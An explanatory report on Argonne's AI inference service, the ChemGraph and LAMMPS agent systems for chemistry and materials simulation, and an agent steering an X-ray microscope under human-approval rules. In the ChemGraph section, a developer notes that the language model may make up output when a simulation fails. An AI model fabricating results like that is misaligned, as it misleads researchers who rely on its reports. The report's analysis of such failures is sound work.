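All the general-purpose models are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run the models on their own machines. The catalogue also has smaller, more specialised models. The table shows examples from Salim's list in August 2026.

| Kind of model | Examples | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google), gpt-oss (OpenAI), Nemotron (NVIDIA) | answers questions, writes code, runs agents |
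| Embedding model | SFR-Embedding-Mistral (Salesforce) | turns text into lists of numbers, so that software can find passages with similar meanings |
| Vision model | SAM 3 (Meta), DINOv3 (Meta) | outlines or describes objects in images |
| Scientific language model | AuroraGPT, AstroSage-70B | answers questions about science in general or astronomy |
| Genome model | GenSLM | analyses genetic sequences |
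| Particle physics model | seven models from a project with other DOE facilities | analyses physics data |

A researcher can give SAM 3, one of the vision models, a microscope image of pollen and the phrase "spiky sphere", and it outlines the grains that match. ALCF wants researchers to use such models on images from X-ray sources while an experiment is still running.

ALCF also uses the service to run AskALCF, an assistant that answers questions about the facility's computers. An embedding model finds relevant passages in the manuals, and a language model uses them to write an answer. For chemists, the service supplies the language models that ChemGraph, an agent system for molecular simulations, uses.

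The 2026 catalogue no longer includes Chinese models. The developers' 2025 paper listed several from Alibaba's Qwen family, and ALCF's *Using an Inference Endpoint*, a guide from October 2025, listed DeepSeek-R1 on Metis. The catalogue gives no reason for the change, which matters for quality because Chinese developers make many of the strongest open-weight models.

Anyone with an Argonne or ALCF account can log in, and researchers at other Department of Energy laboratories can ask for access, according to ALCF's *AI Inference*. ALCF director Michael Papka told Woodie that these researchers included people at 12 laboratories working on Genesis projects. They can log in with their existing institutional accounts once ALCF adds them to a list. Getting access this way is far quicker than competing for time on Aurora, which takes months, although batch mode still requires an active ALCF allocation.

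### Why not use a commercial model?

The best commercial models are stronger than the ones Argonne can download. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about four months on average. It also estimates that both kinds can handle software tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but that closed models are better at longer ones. The lag at Argonne is probably greater, because Mozilla's estimate is for the best open-weight models, while the ALCF catalogue includes many older ones and no Chinese ones.

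One argument for hosting models anyway is control over data. Some laboratories have data that they cannot give to an outside company, or custom models trained on such data. They can run those models on their own machines and restrict them to approved users. Very large datasets are also easier to analyse where they are already stored, but interactive requests are limited to 10 megabytes, so this mostly helps batch jobs and special tools for transferring images. Secrecy hardly matters for the chemist with a paragraph from a published article. It matters more for unpublished results, but requests to Sophia pass through Amazon's cloud, which weakens the argument for using it. A laboratory could also negotiate privacy terms with a commercial provider.

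Reproducibility is a stronger argument, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial model and researchers then can't repeat an analysis with it. ALCF makes this case in its annual report, contrasting its service with commercial models that "can change without notice". Models can also disappear from ALCF's catalogue, as Qwen and DeepSeek did, but a researcher who has recorded the exact version can usually download the same parameters and run them elsewhere. The answers may still differ slightly because of random sampling and differences in hardware or software.

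The financial case depends on how busy the machines are. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. Running such a model on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, but only if the hardware is fully used. Ornn sells data on computing prices, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

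Argonne's early use was far below that level. Eleven billion tokens between July 2024 and December 2025 averages about 250 per second, while a single Sophia node running Llama 70B produced 1,677 per second in the speed test. At Ornn's prices, all 11 billion tokens would have cost roughly $1,300 to $3,900. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the cost of reading long inputs, and some of Argonne's models are more expensive to run. Still, saving money on tokens cannot have been a good reason to reserve ten nodes.

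The trial did not require a new machine, because Argonne already owned Sophia. But Argonne acquired Tara mainly for inference, so Tara will need heavy use to be cheaper than buying tokens from a company. Demand has grown since the trial. In August, Salim described demand from agents and Genesis projects as "rapidly increasing". Agents can use far more text than people typing questions, because they often send the history of their work back to the model at every step.

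Researchers may also prefer the commercial tools they already know. In *SC'26 recap*, Lockwood (2026) judged that many computing centres at the SC26 supercomputing conference in November were setting up AI services without a clear direction. Their users had started running Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, without waiting for the centres to prepare. Lockwood works at VAST Data, which sells data storage for AI, but the point about users does not depend on that. The $2.4 billion in tools and credits that companies pledged to the Genesis consortium, as Wilkinson reported, will make commercial models even easier to choose.

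Researchers can keep using a familiar agent with Argonne's models, however. The service accepts requests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so many agent programs can switch to it by changing the server address. Lockwood describes a Harvard study that suggests another possible advantage of local models. The study found that agents on a shared supercomputer ran file-handling commands 49 times as often as people did, which can slow the system for everyone. Lockwood attributes this to training on examples from laptops and isolated test machines. A laboratory could in principle train an open-weight model to put less load on shared storage, but with a closed model it is mostly limited to adjusting the instructions and tools.

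In August, the Argonne service still could not stream answers reliably. Commercial services normally stream an answer, sending each piece of text as the model produces it. Without reliable streaming, a connection can stay silent for so long that a server along the way closes it. Salim warned that this could interrupt long agent runs and said that ALCF was working on it.

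## 2025 to 2026: AI agents for chemistry and materials simulation

When Argonne National Laboratory launched the inference service in May 2026, it said researchers were using the service for physics, chemistry and materials science, and gave ChemGraph as a recent example. ChemGraph is a free program in which AI agents set up and run chemistry simulations from requests in plain language. In August, Argonne publicised a second agent system, which simulates metals and other solids. Both systems run simulations and do no laboratory work, and their developers published the main results months before Tara entered service. In the release on Tara's launch, carried by Targeted News Service, Argonne promised scientists tools to "automate discovery workflows", and the two systems give a fairly concrete idea of what that means in chemistry and materials science.

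### Why a chemist would want an agent

A simulation can estimate how much heat a reaction releases, or how strongly a catalyst holds on to a molecule, before anyone mixes chemicals. Setting one up is slow because the chemist has to choose among many methods, and each simulation program has its own input format. A small mistake in an input file can crash the run or, worse, produce a wrong answer that looks normal.

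Venkat Viswanathan of the University of Michigan told Chemistry World that people may spend two or three years working out how to run even one high-quality calculation. He helps develop a competing agent system, so he has some interest in describing the problem as severe. Murat Keçeli, one of ChemGraph's developers at Argonne, told the magazine that computational chemistry does not affect chemistry research as much as it could, partly because the methods are hard to apply. Gaulin's *ChemGraph Uses AI Agents to Automate Chemistry Simulations* lists catalysts, energy storage, critical minerals and combustion among ChemGraph's intended uses.

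### How ChemGraph turns a request into a simulation

*ChemGraph as an agentic framework for computational chemistry workflows* (Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli, 2026) describes the six tools that ChemGraph gives a language model. Each tool is a short program built on software that chemists already use. One takes a molecule's name and returns its SMILES string, which represents atoms and bonds as text. Another turns the string into a three-dimensional structure, with a position for every atom. A third runs the simulation. Of the other three, one reads a structure from a file, one saves a structure to a file, and one does arithmetic.

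After the language model finishes its tool calls, it either writes an ordinary answer or passes the results to a second agent that fills in a fixed form. The developers used the form for testing because a program can score it.

The simulation tool offers several methods, which differ mainly in speed and accuracy:

- GFN2-xTB solves a simplified version of the quantum-mechanical equations, using values that its creators fitted in advance. It is fast and rough.
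- Density functional theory (DFT) solves a fuller version. It is usually more accurate and takes far longer.
- MACE and UMA are neural networks trained on large numbers of DFT results. They predict energies and forces at a small fraction of DFT's cost.

All of them connect to ChemGraph through the same software library, so switching from one to another, even to an unsuitable method, takes little more than changing a setting. Every request in the developers' tests specified the method, so the tests did not measure how well a language model would choose one. Making that choice is a large part of what an expert contributes to a real project.

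### An example: burning methane

Pham and colleagues demonstrate ChemGraph on the combustion of methane, the main component of natural gas. One molecule of methane reacts with two of oxygen to form one of carbon dioxide and two of water. The user asks ChemGraph to calculate the reaction's enthalpy change at 400 kelvin (127°C) using GFN2-xTB. The enthalpy change is the heat a reaction absorbs at constant pressure, so it is negative when the reaction gives off heat.

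ChemGraph, using OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini here, makes 12 tool calls, three for each of the four substances. The enthalpies in this table come from standard reference data, not from ChemGraph, and are included to show the arithmetic.

| Substance | SMILES string (calls 1–4) | Atoms to place (calls 5–8) | Enthalpy at 400 K, kJ per mole (calls 9–12) | Molecules in the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
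| Methane | C | 5 | −78 | 1 used |
| Oxygen | O=O | 2 | 0 | 2 used |
| Carbon dioxide | O=C=O | 3 | −394 | 1 made |
| Water | O | 3 | −243 | 2 made |

**Calls 1 to 4** translate the names into SMILES strings. SMILES leaves out most hydrogen atoms, so "O" means water, while oxygen gas is "O=O". A model that wrote the strings from memory could easily confuse the two. In the tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes skipped the tool and wrote SMILES strings from its own knowledge, or declined to look up a long systematic name because it assumed the tool could not handle one. Keçeli told Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Argonne's ChemGraph opens quantum chemistry to non-experts, tracks AI model performance*, that models can often write correct strings from memory for small molecules, but for larger ones "they confidently give the user the wrong structure."

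**Calls 5 to 8** assign each atom a position in space. The four molecules have 13 atoms in total, each with three coordinates, and the language model has to copy all 39 numbers into the later simulation calls. A single agent is most likely to make mistakes here. Pham and colleagues found that the models, especially the smaller ones, mixed up coordinates, atomic numbers and energies once their working text had filled with data.

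**Calls 9 to 12** run the simulations. For each molecule, the program finds the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy, works out how the atoms vibrate, and calculates the enthalpy at 400 kelvin. Many mistakes here are harmless because the program rejects the call. In another task, GPT-4o-mini often entered the name of the simulation method both in the correct field and in the field for the optimisation routine. It usually read the error message and tried again, which used an extra call.

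Mistakes that produce no error message are more dangerous. If the model left the temperature at 25°C, the answer would change by only about one kilojoule, and nobody would notice. An oxygen molecule has two unpaired electrons, and a calculation that ignores them can finish normally but give the wrong energy. A computational chemist would know to check for this, but many of ChemGraph's intended users would not.

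After the last call, the model adds up the values for the products and subtracts those for the starting materials. With the reference values, carbon dioxide and two waters total −880, and subtracting methane's −78 gives −802 kilojoules per mole of methane. If the model counted only one molecule of water, it would get −559. ChemGraph has an arithmetic tool, but the developers' solution uses only the 12 calls above, so they presumably expected the language model to do this sum itself.

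Thang Pham told Rock-Torcivia that the language model may also make up the output when a simulation fails in an uncommon way, and somebody has to read the logs to find out what happened.

### Dividing the work among several agents

The developers built a second version of ChemGraph to deal with the crowded working text. A planner agent reads the request and splits it into four jobs, one for each substance. An executor agent does each job with the same tools as before, then passes on a short summary. An aggregator agent calculates the final answer from the summaries, the plan and the original request.

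An executor working on water is not given methane's coordinates, so it cannot confuse the two. The aggregator receives only the four enthalpies. The executors run one after another, so the design improves accuracy without necessarily saving time. It also adds a point of failure, because if the planner left out a substance, the result would be wrong even if every executor ran correctly.

### The tests and their results

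Pham and colleagues tested ChemGraph on 360 cases across 13 kinds of task. Eleven of the tasks take one to four steps, and the team ran each on 30 molecules. Six of these start from a molecule's name and five from its SMILES string. They range from looking up a string to calculating a Gibbs free energy, which combines heat and disorder to show whether a change can happen by itself. The other two tasks ask for the enthalpy or free energy of a whole reaction, take nine to 12 steps and cover 15 reactions each.

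On the 11 shorter tasks, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always scored at least about 80%. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, fell to 60% on two of them. It generally called the right tools in the simplest task but then misread their results. The reaction tasks separated the models much more clearly:

| Language model | Enthalpy, one agent | Enthalpy, several agents | Free energy, one agent | Free energy, several agents |
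|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | under 20% | modest gain | under 20% | modest gain |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 87% | 49% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 87% | 69% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 100% | over 83% | 100% |

Dividing the work among several agents let the two small commercial models match or beat a single agent running GPT-4o, a larger and more expensive model. It helped Qwen little, because giving each agent less text to work through cannot make up for errors in the individual tasks. A reaction's result is correct only if the result for every molecule in it is correct, and at 60% accuracy per molecule, a reaction with four molecules would be correct about 13% of the time.

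The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the work, *ChemGraph* (Pham, Tanikanti and Keçeli, 2025), used ten reactions per task instead of 15. In that version, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 17% to 77% on enthalpy, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 80% on free energy with one agent, 11 points higher than in the later test. With so few reactions, one or two hard ones can change a score considerably. The developers averaged three runs of each reaction task because the models' results varied even at the setting meant to make them most consistent.

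A more basic limitation is how the developers defined a correct answer. For each case, they worked out how an expert would solve the problem with ChemGraph's own tools and used that as the reference. A score of 100% therefore means that the agents ran the same calculation an expert would have run, not that the result agrees with a laboratory measurement. If the reference calculation treated oxygen's electrons wrongly, an agent that did the same would still score 100%. This is a sensible way to test whether a language model can operate the software, as the developers intended, but a chemist still needs separate evidence that the method suits the problem.

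### Newer models

The models in those tests were already old when the paper came out. The developers now run the public *ChemGraph Leaderboard*, for which they test a range of models on 40 questions every day. In mid-May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and o3 led with 39 correct answers each (97.5%). GPT-4o scored 95% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 77.5%. Nine of the 23 models answered all ten reaction questions correctly.

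The only question the three leading models missed was about vibrations. None of the 23 models got both questions in that category right, so the question or its reference answer may be flawed. Some low scores also look like technical failures. Claude Opus 4.1 dropped to 7.5% after averaging 71% over the week, and GPT-5 scored zero on everything, including simple lookups that much weaker models handled. Smaller swings are also common, as with o3, which averaged 88% over the same week.

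The leaderboard accepts a numerical answer within 5% of the reference. For methane combustion, that would allow an error of about 40 kilojoules per mole, roughly ten times the error computational chemists usually regard as good accuracy. The tolerance probably matters little, because an agent that runs the right calculation gets almost exactly the reference value.

Even 97.5% is low for unsupervised work. If the same rate held in a search through 10,000 molecules, 250 results would be wrong, with nothing to mark them. Keçeli similarly told Rock-Torcivia that "we don't want that 1 percent mistake," because a wrong result at the start can cause serious problems later. He advises users to look up which models are reliable for their task.

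Better models may also make it less important to divide the work among agents. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), another agent system for chemistry, uses a single agent. Instead of more agents, it relies on an execution engine that defines the type of data each step takes in and passes on. This addresses the same weakness that ChemGraph's executors address, since ordinary software does not lose its place in a long list of coordinates. Its developers have tried it on university-level quantum chemistry exercises and on multistep problems such as predicting the spectra of molecules in solution. Nobody seems to have compared the two designs on the same tasks with the same language model, so it is unclear which works better.

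### The materials agents

On August 6, 2026, Argonne National Laboratory announced a team of AI agents that would make molecular dynamics, a simulation method, easier to use and speed up the discovery of new materials. The research behind the announcement, *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations* (Vriza, Kornu and colleagues, 2025), dates from the previous December.

A molecular dynamics program calculates the force on every atom from the positions of its neighbours, moves the atoms forward by a tiny time step, and repeats. The forces come from an interatomic potential, a formula or table that researchers have fitted to a particular material. Using a potential is much faster than solving quantum-mechanical equations at every step, so the program can handle thousands of atoms or more. The results can only be as good as the potential. One that describes solid gold well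 may be poor for liquid gold and useless for gold mixed with copper.

Vriza and colleagues automated LAMMPS, a widely used program for molecular dynamics, together with the other software that a researcher would need before and after a run. They divided the work among 11 agents:

| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Administrator | takes the user's request, assigns work and executes the other agents' functions |
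| Structure | builds the starting crystal |
| Potential | finds a potential for the material and checks that the file is valid |
| Web scraper | searches websites for potentials and for known properties of the material |
| LAMMPS input | writes the instructions for the simulation |
| Input reviewer | reads error messages and corrects the instructions |
| HPC | sends files to a computing cluster, submits jobs and fetches the results |
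| Elastic constants | handles calculations of stiffness |
| Phonopy | handles calculations of how the crystal vibrates |
| Melting point | handles simulations of melting |
| Results analysis | reads the output, examines images and draws graphs |

The agents rely heavily on what experts have prepared. Their instructions describe each procedure in detail, and to calculate stiffness, they mainly edit ready-made LAMMPS files. "Autonomous" here mostly means that the system can follow a known procedure from start to finish and fix ordinary faults.

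The developers tested it on gold, iron, titanium, silicon, a nickel–copper alloy and a gold–copper alloy. When the agents calculated gold's vibrations, their first attempts to download a potential failed, but they found one elsewhere. LAMMPS then rejected two commands in the input file, and the agents fixed both. They created 192 copies of the crystal, each with one atom slightly out of place, ran them all on the cluster, and combined the forces into a graph of the crystal's vibrations. The graph matched the one a human expert produced.

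The 192 runs were probably far more than necessary. The crystal had 32 atoms, and moving each one back and forth along three axes gives exactly 192 arrangements. All the atoms in a perfect gold crystal are equivalent, so the standard procedure would use this symmetry and need only one arrangement. The extra runs add little time in molecular dynamics, where each run is quick, but with DFT they could extend the computing from an afternoon to weeks.

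### How the agents judge whether a metal has melted

Melting is the most demanding test because the agents have to make decisions partway through. A perfect crystal has no surface where melting can start, so when heated it can stay solid well above its real melting point. Researchers avoid this problem by starting with a sample that is half crystal and half liquid.

The agents first hold the top half of the atoms still and heat the bottom half to around 3,000 kelvin. They make an image of the result and give it to a vision model, a language model that can also process images. If the model classifies the sample as roughly half solid and half liquid, the agents continue. Otherwise they change the settings and repeat the step. Next they heat the whole sample from room temperature to about 1,000 degrees above the expected melting point. A second vision model checks for remaining rows of atoms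 and can prompt a longer, hotter or slower run.

Finally, the results agent plots the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the sample by one degree. It peaks sharply at the temperature where the material melts. For the nickel–copper alloy, the peak came at about 1,604 kelvin. That is plausible, since mixtures of copper and nickel melt between the melting points of pure copper (1,358 kelvin) and pure nickel (1,728 kelvin).

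Both vision models were OpenAI's o3. The developers also tried GPT-4o and the small open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which were slightly less accurate on complex structures but still dependable.

### What the comparison with human experts tested

Vriza and colleagues compared the results with simulations by human experts, which they treated as correct. For five of the six materials, the spacing of the atoms and the energy holding the crystal together matched to the last digit. For the sixth, a gold–copper alloy, the spacing differed by 0.2% and the energy by 0.018%.

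However, the experts started from the crystal structures and potentials that the agents had already chosen. The same program with the same starting files should find the same lowest-energy crystal, whoever runs it. Identical numbers are therefore good evidence that the agents can operate LAMMPS correctly, including the steps where they had to recover from errors, but almost no evidence about whether they choose structures and potentials well.

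This sort of check can miss a mistake, as the titanium results show. Titanium's crystal is hexagonal, so its first two edge lengths should be equal, but both the agents and the human expert list 2.96 and 2.57 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The second value is exactly what one would get by reading off the width of the simulation box instead of the crystal's slanted edge, which is longer. The slip is small and the underlying simulation is probably fine, but the table records the shared mistake as perfect agreement.

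Vriza and colleagues write that the choice of potential affects the results more than anything else and calls for human judgement, and that "the agent should not be held responsible" for errors that come from it. This is fair as a rule for scoring, since no operator can get good results from a bad potential, but it fits less well with the system's purpose. One of the 11 agents exists to find the potential, and Argonne National Laboratory presents the system as a way for novices to use tools that traditionally required expertise. A novice who accepts the agent's choice has nobody to provide the judgement that the developers consider necessary.

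A more informative test would have experts and agents work separately on the same question, then compare both sets of results with laboratory measurements. The six materials would suit this test well because scientists have measured their properties many times. But it would be a weak test of discovery, because the web scraper can look up the known values and researchers often fit potentials to those measurements. No laboratory has yet confirmed a property that the agents predicted for a new material. The developers hope to connect the system to automated laboratories later.

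### Which computers and language models did the work

Pham and colleagues ran all the ChemGraph tests on a single node of Aurora. Of the four models, only Qwen2.5-14B ran at Argonne, through the ALCF's inference system, and the other three ran on their makers' computers. The materials agents sent their simulations to Carbon, a cluster at Argonne's Center for Nanoscale Materials, or used a local copy of LAMMPS. The main text names the vision models behind these agents but not the other language models.

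The best results in both projects came from commercial models that Argonne cannot host. Qwen2.5-14B, the only open-weight model in the ChemGraph tests, was the weakest, and the service no longer offered it by 2026. All 23 models on the leaderboard in May were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the paper nor the leaderboard has a score for any of the language models that the service offered in August, such as gpt-oss or Nemotron. Newer open-weight models are much stronger than Qwen2.5-14B and may well be good enough. The developers could easily check, since they already have the 40 questions and a program that scores them.

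Keçeli told Rock-Torcivia that he would like to use small models that a laboratory can run itself, for reasons of cost and privacy. NVIDIA is also trying to make open models better at this kind of task. In November 2026 it released Nemotron for Science, a package containing an open model, a chemistry dataset and instructions for training specialised agents.

A chemist asking a single question would gain little from more inference capacity. In the ChemGraph tests, the language model typically added less than a minute per case, excluding simulation time. The extra capacity becomes useful when a researcher wants to study thousands of molecules at once, because each has its own executor making several requests.

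That kind of project also needs simulation time, which normally means waiting in the queue. Training slides by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025) describe running the language model and the simulations inside the same job, so that once the job starts, the agent can launch one simulation after another without queueing again. This is harder to set up, and the language model takes up nodes that could otherwise run simulations. A model on Tara would leave those nodes free, but the agent would then have to send every request to another machine.

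ChemGraph's ability to submit jobs to the queue by itself was still in development. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Chemgraph* (2025) listed job submission among its "current and emerging" capabilities, and in January 2026 Pham and colleagues described automatic job scripts as work in progress.

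## October 2026: an AI agent steers an X-ray microscope

The chemistry and materials agents worked only with simulations. In a trial first reported on October 5, 2026, an AI agent at Argonne controlled a real instrument, an X-ray microscope at the Advanced Photon Source. Researchers asked the agent in plain language to find the boundary between two regions of a semiconductor chip. The agent used live images to decide where to scan next and found the boundary, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026).

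The researchers made the task harder by starting the search deep inside one of the regions, so nobody could give the agent the right coordinates in advance. *ИИ впервые сел за пульт рентгеновского микроскопа* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of Argonne's account, describes the instrument as a hard X-ray nanoprobe, which scans a sample with a very narrow beam. The trial took place before Tara entered service in November, so it is evidence of what the older inference service could do.

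### Why searching uses up beam time

The Advanced Photon Source has 68 beamlines and hosts about 6,000 experiments a year (Cherukara, 2024, *AI Enabled Science at the Advanced Photon Source*). That is about 88 experiments per beamline, so the average experiment could last only about four days even if the X-rays ran all year. A team that spends a day searching for the right spot loses at least a quarter of an average visit.

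Searching is slow because a detailed image covers very little of the sample. If each image shows a square 10 micrometres wide, covering one square millimetre takes 10,000 images. A quick scan of the whole sample may be too coarse to show the feature. The chip's design drawings may not help either, since features such as defects are in different places on different chips.

Slow processing makes this worse. If the team can't see its images until after the visit, it may discover too late that the sample was misaligned or a setting was wrong, as Lab Manager's *Researchers collaborating on imaging data analysis using AI* points out.

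### How ptychography makes an image

The microscope used ptychography, a method that computes a sharp image from X-ray scattering patterns taken at overlapping spots. It has four main parts:

1. **Overlapping spots.** A narrow X-ray beam lights up one small spot on the sample, then moves by less than its own width. Reliable results typically require neighbouring spots to overlap by 60% to 70%, according to *A unified self-supervised framework for single-frame Fresnel CDI and overlapped ptychography* (2026).
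2. **Scattering patterns.** Structures in the sample scatter the X-rays. The scattered waves reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others, which leaves a pattern of bright and dark areas on a detector behind the sample. Each spot produces one pattern.
3. **Lost phase.** Every wave that reaches the detector has a strength and a phase, which describes where its crests are. The detector counts only how much X-ray light arrives, which gives the square of the strength and nothing about the phase. Quite different samples can therefore produce the same pattern.
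4. **Reconstruction.** A program starts with a guess at the sample, computes the patterns it would produce and compares them with the measured ones. It corrects the guess and repeats until the two agree. The exact shape of the beam is also uncertain, so the program refines its estimate of that too, as *PtyRAD* (2025) explains.

A small example shows why the overlap matters. Suppose a sample has three points in a row, which let through waves of strength 3, 1 and 2, and the beam covers two points at a time. The detector has two pixels. The two waves add at one pixel and subtract at the other. When the beam covers the first two points, the pixels measure intensities of (3 + 1)² = 16 and (3 − 1)² = 4. Strengths of 1 and 3 would give the same two numbers, so this pattern alone is not enough to determine the order.

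The second spot covers the middle and last points and gives 9 and 1, which fits either 1 and 2 or 2 and 1. The middle point must be 3 or 1 to fit the first measurement and 1 or 2 to fit the second, so it is 1, and the whole row is 3, 1, 2. A real reconstruction has far too many unknowns to list the possibilities like this, so the program has to approach the answer by repeated correction.

### Why ordinary reconstruction is too slow to steer by

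Overlap also increases the amount of data. With a beam one micrometre wide and 65% overlap in both directions, a square 10 micrometres wide needs about 800 patterns, roughly eight times as many as it would without overlap. Conventional programs on standard hardware process between 0.1 and 1 pattern per second, according to *A unified self-supervised framework*, so one small image would take between 13 minutes and more than two hours. A search with 20 images would take at least four hours at the faster speed and nearly two days, or about half of an average visit, at the slower speed.

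GPUs shorten these times considerably, but detectors have become faster too. Argonne estimates that scanning one square millimetre can generate 200 terabytes of data at 16 gigabits per second. At that rate, just recording the data takes about 28 hours.

Adding processors helps less than one might expect. Some programs correct the image one spot at a time, which means much of the work must be done in sequence. Others process all the patterns at once, which takes a lot of memory and computing in every round, as *Stochastic Optimisation for Scalable Ptychographic Image Reconstruction* (2026) explains.

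A neural network can save time by skipping some of the rounds. *Machine Learning-Augmented Acceleration of Iterative Ptychographic Reconstruction* (2026) describes a method in which an ordinary program runs the first rounds, a trained network turns the result into a better estimate, and the ordinary program runs the final rounds. This nearly halved the total time, and a synchrotron beamline already uses the method in production. But cutting the wait from an hour to half an hour is not enough if the microscope needs an image before every move.

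### PtychoFM

Argonne's solution was PtychoFM, an AI model that produces images almost as fast as the instrument collects data. Antipov reports that the agent could see the result of a scan within seconds. Developers of such models generally do most of the computing beforehand, by training a network on many examples of patterns and their corresponding images. The network then converts new patterns into images in a single pass instead of many rounds of correction.

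Argonne had already shown with an earlier network that this could be fast enough. That network processed 2,000 frames per second on a palm-sized device at the Advanced Photon Source, while supercomputers kept training it on incoming data.

Accuracy is the harder problem. *Towards generalizable deep ptychography neural networks* (2025) found that successful neural reconstructions from real X-ray data were still rare. Both the samples and the beam vary a great deal. Many networks also ignored the overlap between spots, which discards the information that settled the order of the three points above. Such a network has to rely instead on what it learned from other samples, so it could produce a convincing image of something that isn't there.

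Lab Manager describes a billion-parameter model with the physics of this kind of imaging built in. This is probably PtychoFM or a version of it, since the same collaboration developed PtychoFM and tested it with ptychography at the Advanced Photon Source. The built-in physics should reduce the risk of invented details, but it is unclear by how much, because there seems to be no published paper on PtychoFM or figure for its accuracy.

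But rough images may be good enough for steering, because the agent only has to recognise which region it is in. Once it has found the boundary, the researchers can run a slower, more reliable program on the same scattering patterns to get the image they will analyse.

### From one scan to the next

During the trial, the system repeated the following steps:

1. The microscope scanned a small area and recorded the scattering patterns.
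2. PtychoFM turned the patterns into an image.
3. Meta's vision model SAM 3 (Segment Anything Model 3) separated the regions in the image.
4. The agent used the result to choose a direction and the position of the next scan.
5. The microscope moved there, and the process started again. When the agent reached the boundary, it switched to a more detailed scan.

The third step used the ALCF Inference Service. The team's software sent requests to SAM 3 during the experiment, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. The site does not mention where PtychoFM or the agent's language model ran. PtychoFM probably ran close to the instrument or had its own data connection, because a detector producing 16 gigabits per second would reach the service's 10-megabyte limit on interactive requests in 5 milliseconds. A finished image is much smaller and easy to send.

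Using a separate model to mark the regions makes sense given earlier work at Argonne. In *EAA*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 on a different microscope at the Advanced Photon Source. The agent looked at the images directly. They asked it to find a Siemens star, a disc made of radial spokes, on a test sample. It moved across the sample in a grid, saw part of the star in its sixth image and stopped after the eighth with the star roughly centred. The centre was already visible in the seventh image, so a human operator could have read its coordinates from the axes and moved exactly there in one step.

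Du and colleagues also measured how well several models could read the position of a crosshair in an image:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | under 5 pixels |
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | around 10 pixels or less |
| GPT-4o | 32 pixels |
| Gemma 3 27B (open-weight) | about 43 pixels |

The most accurate model took over 30 seconds to answer. SAM 3 can outline a region pixel by pixel, and ordinary software can calculate a position from the outline, so the language model doesn't have to estimate it from the image. This could also make it easier to use a weaker open-weight model as the agent.

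It is not clear whether the October agent was developed from EAA. It may also have drawn on CALMS, an Argonne system that has operated a hard X-ray nanoprobe, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *CALMS*. Du and colleagues had let AI decide where to point an X-ray microscope by February, so Antipov goes too far in calling the October trial the first time anyone had done so. The use of ptychography was probably newer. It produces sharper images, but its data previously took too long to process.

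### When the agent asks a person

The agent could carry out operations that the developers had classified as low-risk by itself. For anything riskier, or when it was unsure, it had to ask a person for approval or further instructions. Neither Antipov nor MoveTheNeedle.news lists the operations in each group. The low-risk group presumably includes moving to a nearby position, but not large movements that could drive the sample into another part of the instrument.

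EAA's software checks every motor position against fixed limits and rejects any command outside them, after which the agent can try again. Users can require human approval for any tool, and EAA requires it by default before the agent runs code it has written.

The fixed limits are probably more dependable than a rule that the agent should ask when it is unsure, because they work even if the language model is confidently wrong. If PtychoFM produced a clear but false image, for example, neither SAM 3 nor the agent would have an obvious reason to ask for help.

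### How good was it?

The trial shows that the whole chain can work on a real instrument. Images arrived within seconds, and the agent found the boundary. But Antipov and MoveTheNeedle.news report neither the total time nor the number of scans, so there is little basis for judging how well the chain works.

MoveTheNeedle.news notes two other important gaps in Argonne's account. One is that it doesn't compare the agent with an experienced operator. The benefit of the trial came partly from fast images, which would also help a human. A skilled person using PtychoFM might have found the boundary as quickly or more quickly, as in the search for the Siemens star. Even if it were no faster, the agent would be useful at three in the morning or to a visitor who had never used the instrument.

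The other gap is a success rate across different chips. One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails half the time could easily produce it. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than 10% of the time, the researchers would need about 29 successes in a row, preferably on chips with different layouts. Even a modest failure rate could cancel out the benefit if a failed search took hours and nobody was watching.

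A comparison with simpler automation would be just as useful. Once SAM 3 can tell the two regions apart, a short program could move the microscope in a straight line until the second region appeared, and that might well have found this boundary too. Argonne also has an older AI method called FAST, which uses the data collected so far to choose the next points to measure. Argonne says that in one test FAST found every tiny bubble under a thin layer of material by scanning 20% of the sample, in 40 minutes instead of 200. FAST looks for places where the material changes, which is close to what the agent had to do here. A language model is more likely to be worth using when researchers want to describe a new kind of target, or change their minds halfway through, without writing a new program.

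### SYNAPS-I and the work at Brookhaven

The trial was part of SYNAPS-I (Synergistic Neutron and Photon Science – Intelligence), a ModCon consortium project that aims to develop AI models that X-ray and neutron facilities can share. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory leads the project, with Argonne, Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and SLAC as partners, and about 60 researchers work on it. Its main contact is Alex Hexemer, a scientist at Berkeley's X-ray source, according to Berkeley Lab (2026).

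Ptychography was a natural place to start because its use is growing quickly. In an article by ASNT, a professional society for materials testing, Alec Sandy of Argonne attributed the growth to major upgrades of the X-ray sources at Argonne and Berkeley.

SYNAPS-I also uses SAM 3 for slower work. According to Meta (2026), the team further trained SAM 3 and another Meta model, DINOv3, on beamline images and used them to study how grapevines respond to drought. The system builds a three-dimensional image of a vine stem and marks the vessels that carry water. This takes about 15 minutes on 300 GPUs, whereas an expert used to need a month to label the vessels for each point in time. That is fast enough to plan the next part of an experiment but too slow to choose every movement of a microscope. Neither Meta nor MoveTheNeedle.news says whether the chip trial used this version of SAM 3 or the ordinary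 one.

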